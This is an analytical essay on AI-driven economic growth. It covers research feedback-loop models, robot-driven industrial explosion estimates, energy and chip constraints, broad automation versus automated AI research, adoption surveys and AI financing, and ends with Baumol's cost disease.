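*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the economic loop with several research loops. In the paper's innovation network, progress in one research sector raises productivity in the others. For example, better hardware runs more AI workers, and some of them can improve software. Higher output also funds more machines, including those that run AI.

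Growth becomes explosive if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1.

The symbols have these meanings:

- f_Y is the share of tasks in producing goods and services that AI does.
- f_S, f_H and f_A are the shares of research tasks that AI does in software, in hardware and in general technology, which covers everything else that makes the economy more productive.
- β_S, β_H and β_A measure how fast ideas get harder to find in those three kinds of research. In this notation, r is simply 1/β.
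- α is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines and buildings, usually about a third. (It has nothing to do with Tadepalli's α, the share of research tasks that AI can do.)

To see where the terms come from, suppose the AI workforce grows by 1 per cent. If AI does a fifth of the tasks in hardware research, research effort grows by a fifth of 1 per cent. Dividing by β_H gives the eventual improvement in hardware, which enlarges the AI workforce by the same percentage. Software works the same way. In production, extra AI workers raise output, which funds more chips. General technology also raises output, and dividing by 1−α accounts for the extra output spent on more machines, which raise output again.

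The sum is the total growth in the AI workforce that results from the original 1 per cent increase. If it is more than 1 per cent, each round of growth is bigger than the last.

Davidson and colleagues use β_S = 1 for software, β_H = 0.2 for hardware and β_A = 3.1 for general technology. A given amount of automation therefore counts five times as much in hardware research as in software research. In general technology, it counts only about half as much as in software, even after dividing by 1−α.

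If AI does the same share f of the tasks everywhere, the sum is about 7.5f, and growth becomes explosive once f passes 13 per cent. With automation only in software and hardware research, the sum is 6f and the threshold is 17 per cent. With automation only in hardware research, it is 5f and the threshold is 20 per cent, so hardware accounts for most of the sum in all three cases.

If AI does all software research and nothing else, the sum is exactly 1, the threshold, so software keeps growing exponentially at a constant rate. A little automation anywhere else is then enough to push the sum above 1 and make growth accelerate. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in the other sectors. The sum is then about 1.32, with 0.25 of it from hardware, and the model reaches a singularity within six years.

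The formula also helps explain why Forethought is so confident about chip production. If AI and robots do all production but no research, the sum is again exactly 1, and any automation of research raises it above 1. In a review of the literature, the economists Trammell and Korinek reach the compatible conclusion that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate by itself, while automating research would speed up that increase but might not cause it alone.

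The agreement with Forethought is not independent evidence, though. Forethought's estimates draw on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who co-wrote the innovation-network paper. Its hardware figure comes from an earlier report by their co-author Tom Davidson.

### How much depends on the inputs

The thresholds are low mainly because the figure for hardware returns is high. In *Discussion of “Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?”*, a comment on an early draft for the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, Luk (2025) warned that research inputs are hard to measure and asked whether returns would stay stable. Luk calculated that if hardware returns were 2 instead of 5, the 13 per cent threshold would rise to about 22 per cent. The threshold for hardware research alone would then rise from 20 to 50 per cent.

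There are good reasons to use a number lower than 5. It describes decades in which chipmakers could keep fitting more transistors onto a chip, and Forethought cites experts who think this approach is nearing its limits. Forethought also cut the 5 to 3 because mental work is only part of the effort behind better hardware. If the same correction applies to the network model, the threshold for automation everywhere is about 18 per cent before allowing for physical limits.

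The software figure, β_S = 1, comes from research on chess engines. Chess is convenient because people have measured the strength of chess programs for decades, but a chess engine plays only one game, and researchers don't improve it by training a huge model on most of the internet. Forethought lists an r of 0.8 for computer chess, slightly below the model's value of 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives central estimates above 1, but they fall well below 1 after adjusting for experimental compute.

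The table recalculates the sum for the six-year simulation, in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of everything else, with different returns:

| Software returns (1/β_S) | Sum if hardware returns are 5 | Sum if hardware returns are 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.82 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.17 |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The result holds with either lower hardware returns or software returns of 0.8, but the two together bring the sum just below 1. With software returns of 0.5, growth is not explosive in either column. It would become explosive if the automated share elsewhere rose from 5 to 8 per cent with hardware returns of 5, or to about 15 per cent with hardware returns of 2. The general idea that a few partly automated sectors can make up for a software loop that is too weak alone is therefore more robust than any of the percentages.

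A more serious problem is that the baseline model has no bottlenecks. It sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, so a growing AI workforce can always make up for scarce human work. Suppose AI does 13 per cent of the tasks in hardware research. In the baseline, a millionfold increase in the AI workforce raises research effort about sixfold, and a still larger workforce raises it further without limit. But if the elasticity is 0.5, even infinitely many AI workers can't raise research effort to more than about 1.3 times what people achieve alone, because people still have to do the other 87 per cent. (Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth survives bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.)

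The history of chip design suggests that such limits matter. Chan and colleagues note that better chips have long powered better chip-design tools, which is already a feedback loop. Software now places and connects billions of transistors on a chip, which nobody could do by hand. Yet the industry has needed more and more researchers to keep hardware improving at a steady rate. Either this kind of automation doesn't count towards f_H, or the tasks left to people have slowed the loop. In either case, a survey finding that AI does 20 per cent of the work at a chip company would be poor evidence that explosive growth was about to begin.

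The six years also shouldn't be taken literally, because chips take many months to print and, as Ord showed, a minimum generation time rules out a singularity. If a new chip factory takes three years to build, six years is enough for only two generations of factories, the second funded partly by the first's earnings.

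## Factories, robots and physical technology

Chip factories are slow to build because they need so much physical work, from mining copper to installing machines. If robots could do all of this work, they could also build mines, power stations and more robot factories. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) is named after the resulting feedback loop, in which robot factories build more and better robot factories.

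Machines have helped make machines for centuries without causing explosive growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that this is because machines have always needed people to work with them, so adding more machines eventually achieves little. Robots that could replace nearly all manual workers would remove that limit.

### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical work to speed up later than mental work. Data on physical tasks is expensive to collect, and although a company can run millions of copies of a new AI model straight away, it would need years to build millions of robots.

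The first of their three stages therefore needs no new robots. AI directs human workers, watching them through cameras and microphones and advising each one in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with individual workers becoming twice as productive, better-run firms tripling output, and the manual workforce doubling as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over.

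This estimate looks generous, partly because the figure for firms comes from comparing average firms with the very best. Some of the best firms presumably do well because they have better workers, so multiplying the two gains may count the same advantage twice. Ten times the output would also take far more steel and electricity than today's mines and power stations can supply. Still, this stage could begin early, since it depends only on better AI and on people's willingness to follow its instructions.

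In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. A network of factories makes the parts for the machines that make more factories, so no single robot has to copy itself. Many of the first robots might look like people, because most equipment suits human bodies, but specialised machines would later be more efficient.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines build larger structures. Small things can reproduce quickly. In good conditions, fruit fly populations double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the fastest possible doubling time for robots. The comparison shows only that creatures with brains can reproduce this fast. Robots that double as quickly might not be able to build a power station, and Davidson and Hadshar accept that fruit flies may be too limited for such work.

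### How quickly could production double?

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar first compare the value factories add each year with what the factories are worth. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so it would take about two years to add as much value as those buildings and equipment are worth. They shorten this to roughly a year because AI would run the factories better.

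Davidson and Hadshar's other method is to estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years to allow for building new robot factories, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers. They call the essay a rough note, and in one line of the appendix they write "a few years" instead.

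Capacity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, while capacity that doubles every three years grows about tenfold. At today's 3 per cent a year, world output grows by about a third in that time. Even if the capacity that doubles every year starts growing six years after the other, it catches up three years later.

Robots should also get cheaper as factories make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three then take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. After five and a quarter years there are 512 times as many robots, and the next doubling takes between six and seven weeks. If it takes five doublings instead, there are only about 45 times as many robots by then. The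 range of one to five is based mostly on estimates for other industries, such as chemicals and energy. The one estimate for robots comes from an investment firm that didn't provide its raw data.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a slower example, in which automated factories could reproduce themselves in two years but a quarter of them make other goods, so the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. They think output could double every few years or even months, and faster still when growth peaks.

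Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed estimate of how fast the economy could reproduce itself if robots and computers did all the work, with no other improvement in technology. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* uses US government tables that show what 398 industries buy from one another, along with data on how much equipment each one needs and how fast it wears out. The economy could double in about a year if its owners reinvested everything, or in about two years if they consumed a moderate share. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder's central estimate, it could double in just over two years with full reinvestment. Robot costs matter so little because most of what the economy has to reproduce is ordinary machinery and buildings.

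Such an economy would make more machinery and metal, and fewer consumer goods, than today's. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models this change, which takes several years. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives a central estimate of four to eight months per doubling once production is reorganised for speed.

These figures depend on fast construction. At one doubling every ten months, a factory that takes two years to build ties up resources that could otherwise have more than doubled. Binder thinks robot crews could build factories in three to six months. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. A commenter argued that advanced chips could be a bottleneck for the whole economy because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, so extra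 spending could make up for the delays, but conceded that broad industry categories might hide such a bottleneck.

Raw materials seem less of a problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that producing 100 times as much energy from solar panels would take 20 billion tons of copper, about three times the known and expected deposits. But ordinary rock contains thousands of times more copper, and better panels might need less. Binder finds that poorer metal ores would barely slow growth. Oil is more of a constraint, because building an economy four times as large with today's methods would use up most of the reserves.

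How much people reinvest could also affect which countries lead. If two countries started with equal industry, and one doubled it every year while the other doubled it every two years, the first would have 32 times as much after ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian governments could grow faster by forcing people to consume less or by ignoring environmental rules. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such a government could lose the race to build advanced AI but still take the lead in industry.

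### Measuring takeoff by physical technology

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra measures takeoff by the pace of progress in physical technology. She thinks this reflects how takeoff would feel to people outside AI companies better than a measure of AI ability would.

Cotra's scale measures invention, which can speed up separately from production. Binder's economy doubles every year with no new technology, so it would show no progress on that scale. AI could also design better batteries every week while factories kept making the old ones.

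The sceptics Cotra describes expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon, but they think automating science would make research only modestly faster, or would just stop it from slowing down. Some of the disagreement may come from definitions, because people who expect AGI within a year or two often use the term for something less capable. The disagreement matters because if a six-month lead in AI gave one country a lead of centuries in weapons, that country could probably impose its will on all the others.

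MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much faster change. They calculate that a century of technological progress in a decade would require about a 600-fold increase in research effort, and they think AI will provide far more than that. The calculation is complicated because research also needs laboratories and experiments. In one version, thinking has a weight of 70 per cent, and physical work and equipment together have 30 per cent, so a thousandfold increase in thinking with the same laboratories raises research effort about 126-fold.

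Under that formula, enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments. If it can't, and σ is 0.5, even unlimited thinking raises research effort only 3.3-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments, reuse old data and run simulations, and that companies would pay for more laboratories. These are good reasons to expect some speed-up, but drug trials would still have to wait for patients' bodies to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse also acknowledge in a footnote that their case is no longer clear if researchers soon run out of useful work to do in parallel.

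Their century of progress is also an average over all fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could account for most of it. Cotra's measure excludes those fields. Both forecasts could therefore come true, with a century of progress overall but much less in batteries or spacecraft.

### Could an essential physical task stay human?

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that robots will proliferate once AI can do people's cognitive work. The best-known reason to doubt this is Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find effortless, such as walking or picking up a cup, often take far more computing power than mathematics or logic.

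Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds this idea to a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo. In the model, the amount of work done on a task is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power used on the task, and α is the computing power it takes to replace one unit of labour. Restrepo assumes that α is finite for every task. As computing power grows, AI takes over all the work that growth depends on, and workers' share of total income falls towards zero.

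Bara assumes instead that α is infinite for at least one essential physical task. Q/α is then zero however many chips there are, so only people can do that task. If physical work has a weight of one half in production, workers keep half of all income however rich the economy gets.

But output can still grow rapidly in this model when physical work depends on human labour. Bara sets the elasticity of substitution at 1, so more mental work can always make up for scarce physical work. With a fixed human workforce and a weight of one half, output grows with the square root of computing power. If computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, the estimate for today's chip supply, output grows about 1.8-fold a year. Physical work would limit output only if it were also hard to substitute for. The model also takes the growth of computing power as given, although making chips requires physical work.

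An infinite α is hard to believe for tasks that most people can do, because the human body does them on about 100 watts. Bara acknowledges that α may instead be finite but extremely large, in which case robots eventually take over these tasks unless computing power stops growing first. In Bara's numerical example, a unit of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as a unit of mental work. The table shows when AI could do each kind of work under Bara's growth assumption and two faster ones.

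| Growth in computing power | Mental work | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| 22% a year (Bara) | 11.5 years | 92 years |
| 3.3-fold a year | 1.9 years | 15 years |
| 3.3-fold a year, and tasks need a third as much each year | 1 year | 8 years |

So the 92 years come mostly from the slow growth of computing power in the example. The ten-million-fold gap is also the top of the range of estimates Bara cites, which starts at a hundredfold. But the example has only half a million full-time workers, and a workforce a thousand times as large would add about six years in the second row.

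The model counts only computing power, so its faster dates aren't forecasts. A robot also needs good hands, a battery and experience of the physical world, and more chips may not supply these. This is a better reason to expect physical work to lag than an infinite computing requirement, but it's a reason to expect a delay, not a permanent role for people.

### Robots in 2026

Robots are still far from replacing manual workers. Binder wrote in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, revised in May 2026, that humanoid robots cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, that companies make few of them, and that current models may lack dexterity and intelligence. Tesla hopes to eventually sell its Optimus robot for less than $20,000. At the $30,000 assumed in Binder's main calculation, a robot that did $260,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in about six weeks. At $300,000, it would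 take 14 months. Both figures assume a robot as capable as a person.

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dexterous as "an extremely drunk person". They thought control was one of the main problems, since surgical robots can be very precise when humans control them. One such robot can peel a quail's egg without damaging the membrane inside, although the source is a paid advertisement by a robotics company. If control is what holds robots back, better AI might improve them quickly.

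Even good robots would start from a small base. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in 2025 that companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. Reaching a billion from 100,000 takes a little over 13 doublings. That would take about 27 years if production doubled every two years, roughly the pace of popular products such as smartphones and electric cars, or about 13 years if it doubled annually. Converting existing car factories to make robots could speed up the early doublings.

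Robots might become much cheaper during such an expansion. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if robots followed the same curve, they would cost about 97.5 per cent less by the time factories made a billion a year. But solar power took almost fifty years to grow by a similar factor.

### Electricity, grids and memory

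AI already depends on equipment that people build slowly. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and projected that they would use 950 by 2030. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the projection had risen to about 1,000 by November. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) notes that this higher figure is for a scenario based on governments' stated policies.

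Doubling in five years means growth of about 15 per cent a year. In the April report, the electricity use of AI-focused data centres triples over the same period, growing by about 25 per cent a year, after rising by 50 per cent in 2025. AI's output can grow much faster than its electricity use, because the energy needed for a given AI task has recently been falling at least tenfold a year. But people also use AI for more demanding work, and a reasoning or agentic task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

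Several shortages hold back construction. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) also reports a shortage of chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working unit. Connections to the grid are slow, so some American developers plan to burn gas on site. To have a reliable supply, they would have to build 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than they need, and gas turbines are scarce.

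*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. If they ran constantly at that capacity, they would use about 440 terawatt-hours a year, which is most of the increase in annual electricity use that the IEA projects for all data centres by 2030. Morales calls power grids, not chips, the bottleneck, but the memory shortage suggests that companies will have to overcome both constraints.

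Energy might also limit how fast a robot economy grows. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* finds that, with current technology, energy production limits growth more than any other sector, because power stations take a long time to produce enough to replace themselves.

The IEA expects any boost to economic growth from AI to raise world energy demand by only 1 to 4 per cent by 2035. Its projections don't consider an industrial explosion, so they don't settle whether one is possible. They are better evidence of what people can build before robots do much of the work. Robots could eventually make turbines and lay power lines, but the first robot factories will have to compete with data centres for chips and electricity.

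## Everyday work: could broad automation come before automated AI research?

Forethought expects AI to speed up software first and factories last. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett instead expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs, such as those of shop workers, estate agents and IT staff, before it can do everything a researcher does. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a response to their essay, contrasts this with the more familiar story of an intelligence explosion followed by an industrial explosion.

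### How much growth comes from research?

Erdil and Barnett attribute about 20 per cent of the growth in US output per hour of work between 1988 and 2022 to research. Output per hour grew by about 1.9 per cent a year over that period. About half of that came from giving workers more equipment, and another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth that extra labour and equipment can't explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics credits private research with 0.2 points, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research adds about as much again, for a total of 0.4 points. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge account for much of the rest.

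They also estimate that 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent, probably five times as much as 1 per cent more research does. The country spends about 20 times as much on ordinary labour as on research labour. So an AI that could do any job would create most of its value in ordinary jobs.

The 20 per cent is probably too low, because better technology makes it worthwhile to buy more equipment. In a standard growth model where owners of equipment receive a third of all income, the 0.4 points eventually rise to 0.6, nearly a third of growth. Erdil and Barnett also consider a study that attributes all growth in total factor productivity to research, but even there research has only about half as much effect on output as labour does. Their conclusion about value holds under both corrections.

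But value doesn't determine order, because companies might automate AI research first and earn most of their money from ordinary work later. The essay's argument about order is based on the skills that research requires. Erdil and Barnett judged that only six of 14 tasks done by medical scientists needed nothing beyond abstract reasoning. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks, and the most important was handling toxic materials safely. They then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations and found that much of the work needed physical presence or complex computer use. They argue that an AI that could run equipment, work with a team and manage a long project could already do most other jobs.

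This is much weaker evidence about AI research, which doesn't involve handling tissue samples. Erdil and Barnett rely instead on the possible shortage of computing power for experiments. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. They calculate that if it were the same in AI research, the software loop would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient. But estimates for AI companies range from about zero to 2.58.

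### Companies can start with their own work

The main reply is that AI companies can automate their own digital work before their customers reorganise theirs. A law firm that wants to use AI has to choose a product, give it access to confidential files, decide who is liable for mistakes and change who does what. An AI company can give a new model to its own engineers before releasing it to anyone else.

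Erdil and Barnett point out that a company captures little of the value of its research, so it has less reason to automate that research. This applies less to AI companies, because a cheaper way to train models cuts the inventor's costs immediately, even if competitors copy it later.

The essay also advises AI companies that agents for ordinary computer work will make more money than brilliant reasoning models for scientists. In practice, the companies haven't had to choose, because they can sell a coding agent and also use it in their own research.

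Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts that a fast takeoff is coming, has noticed the same pattern. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that after writing about how lawyers and journalists should adapt to AI, he found that software engineers and AI researchers were facing the question first.

### A data-rich core

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, give a more general reason why some sectors might pull ahead. In their model, either people or machines (including AI) can do each task. Machines get better at a task as data about it accumulates, and doing the task produces more data. Their productivity is proportional to

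(useful data)^η,

where η is between 0 and 1, so extra data helps less and less. In most of the paper's numerical examples η is 0.2, which means that doubling productivity takes 32 times as much data.

The economy has a core, which is rich in data, and a periphery, which includes everything else. Farboodi and colleagues give software and coding as examples of core sectors. For the periphery,

useful data = w × (core data) + v × (periphery data),

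where w and v measure how much each kind of data helps. If w is 0.01, the core has to produce 100 units of data to help the periphery as much as one unit would if all of it carried over. The core therefore automates first, and weak spillovers delay the rest.

A second source of delay is competition for machines. If the core uses them very productively, owners have less reason to use them elsewhere. Taking a person's productivity as 1, automation of the periphery begins when machines there reach a productivity of

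(Lc / (K(1−c)))^(1/σ) × P^((σ−1)/σ).

Here L and K are the amounts of labour and machinery, c is the core's share of tasks, and P is the productivity of machines in the core. Farboodi and colleagues write that stronger feedback within the core can delay automation elsewhere, but their formula implies this only when σ is above 1. If σ is 2, a hundredfold rise in P makes the threshold ten times as high. If σ is 0.5, the same rise cuts the threshold to a hundredth, because the core makes more than the economy can easily use and machines become cheap relative to people. So if every task is essential, only the weak spillovers delay automation in the periphery.

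The last tasks take a long time to automate in this model. In the long run, the share of tasks that people do falls in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. With η at 0.2, the share halves only when t has grown sixteenfold. Machines can do the remaining tasks, but people keep doing them because using machines is too expensive. This result assumes a fixed stock of machines. When owners reinvest their earnings in more machines, the same model produces explosive growth. Machines may also get cheaper for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

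AI companies can also buy data instead of waiting for it to accumulate. Some firms already pay lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce training material, which could bring automation to the periphery sooner. Nobody has good estimates of the spillovers, so the model can explain a gap between sectors but can't predict how long it will last.

AI research might have its own core and periphery. Coding produces huge amounts of data that programs can check, but choosing a good research question produces perhaps one ambiguous result after weeks of work. Agents have done badly at choosing questions.

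### Diffusion

Even when AI can do a task cheaply, people may take years to start using it for that task. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) separates invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them), adoption (decisions to use those products) and diffusion (the spread of a technology into general use). In an example from the law site Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms take up the tool in large numbers. Each stage has its own speed limit, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity was.

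This fits Erdil and Barnett's expectation that change will spread gradually through the economy, but it suggests, contrary to their view, that AI research could be automated before most other work. Inside an AI company, the same organisation invents a method, builds the tool and decides to use it, so many of the usual delays disappear.

Narayanan questions how much automation will speed up progress. In a September 2026 note on Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan wrote that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster and the benefit to users is unclear. Narayanan expects people to keep the tasks that fall between well-defined ones, because nobody can specify them clearly enough to hand them to AI.

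Software is a reasonable but imperfect precedent, because a software firm's success depends on what its customers want and can absorb, while an AI company benefits from cheaper training even if its customers change nothing. In the July lecture, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

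### What happened in 2026

AI's ability to do ordinary work has improved very quickly. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index*, introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

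This fits Erdil and Barnett's claim about abilities. In the same month, none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own staff. (The comparison is loose, since a freelance project is much narrower than a research job.)

An invented example shows why a success rate of 41 per cent might not change the economy much. Suppose a freelancer charges $600, and an AI attempt costs $120, including the time to check it. A client who tries AI first and hires the freelancer after each failure pays $705 on average at a success rate of 2.5 per cent, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3 per cent the average is $472, a saving of about a fifth. At 90 per cent it is $180, so most of the savings come only when AI becomes reliable.

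Estimates of how many firms use AI vary a lot with the question. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of US businesses telling the Census Bureau they had recently used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. The share jumped to about 18 per cent when the Bureau asked about use in any business function instead, and much of that jump came from the new wording. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) also gives about 18 per cent for the end of 2025. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI by September 2026, but this seems to cover only customers of the payments company Ramp.

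The highest figure, 69 per cent of firms using AI, comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. But the executives themselves used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Even if it doubled what they got done in that time, their output over a 40-hour week would rise by less than 4 per cent. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls adoption among US firms "widespread but shallow".

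Few firms say AI has changed how many people they employ. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3 per cent told the Census Bureau that AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0 per cent said it had reduced it, and 95.7 per cent reported no change. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations.

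They also think the recent rise in US productivity growth is mostly due to causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* is even more sceptical. Labour productivity grew by about 2.5 per cent in the year to early 2026, but total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard firms worked their staff and equipment, grew by only 0.07 per cent.

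In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, he estimates that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent together with the stock market boom. The effect is small because companies import most of the equipment. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen to 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imports. These estimates measure the effect of extra spending, so they would be much the same if nobody used the data centres productively.

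Averages may also hide firms that are doing very well. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") (Feng, 2026) reports that in July Furman divided firms into three groups. Some were temporarily less productive because they had hired people to work out how to use AI. Most had not yet used it on a large scale. Perhaps 10 per cent had already made large gains.

So far, AI has changed AI research more than ordinary work, although it still can't do all of either. Erdil and Barnett expected several disruptive waves of automation before AI transformed anything, and none is visible in the employment figures. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI. But most of the surveys predate the models of autumn 2026. If the remaining research tasks stay difficult for several years, ordinary work could still be automated first.

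### Who pays for the chips?

Slow adoption of AI could also slow AI research by leaving less revenue to pay for more chips. For now, investors and lenders cover much of the cost.

Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) reports a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the AI build-out will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.6 per cent of US GDP a year, a larger share than the railway or telecoms booms took. According to Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026), companies are increasingly paying for it with forms of debt that hide the real risk.

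OpenAI's revenue shows how large the gap is. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The company was spending about two dollars for every dollar of revenue. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) reports that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. OpenAI says its revenue is "rapidly growing".

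If OpenAI had to halve that quarterly loss without earning more, it would have to cut spending by about 25%. It would still need chips to serve paying customers, so most of the cut would probably come from research.

Financial regulators have started to worry about lending for AI. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. Trouble at one company can then spread quickly to others. The Bank also warned that share prices depend on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

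Investors can fund research for a while if they believe those profits will come. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic planned to list its shares in November at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Such a price depends more on what investors think AI will do than on how many firms use it today. It also gives companies a reason to encourage talk of accelerating research. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic itself commissioned METR's assessment.

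A loss of confidence might hurt AI research far more than the wider economy. In Furman's simulation, an end to both the data centre boom and the AI stock gains lowers US growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which is well short of a recession. AI companies would keep the chips they had already bought, unless their creditors took them. They could still try to improve their software using those chips, but they would be much less able to buy more if a shortage of experiments held them back.

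## The whole economy: how slow tasks limit fast ones

Even if investors keep paying and AI research keeps speeding up, the whole economy could still grow at nearly its usual pace. US income per person has risen by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, through electrification, antibiotics, the car and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises an article by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. Perhaps the economy needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2 per cent.

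### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described one reason in the 1960s. A Beethoven string quartet takes four players as long to perform today as it did when he wrote it. But musicians' pay has to roughly keep up with pay in factories, or they will find other jobs, so concerts become increasingly expensive compared with factory goods. If people still want concerts, a growing share of spending goes to work whose productivity hardly improves. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

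It also slows growth. Suppose half of a country's workers make goods and half provide services, and people always want goods and services in the same proportion. Productivity grows by 5 per cent a year in goods and not at all in services. At first, the economy grows by 2.5 per cent a year. After 45 years, only a tenth of the workers are needed to make goods, and the economy grows by only 0.5 per cent a year, even though productivity in goods is still growing by 5 per cent.

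Computers show signs of the same pattern. Their share of US business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). The number of transistors on a chip has grown 50-million-fold since the 1970s and computers are everywhere, but they have become so cheap that they earn a smaller share of total income. We would expect this if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1.

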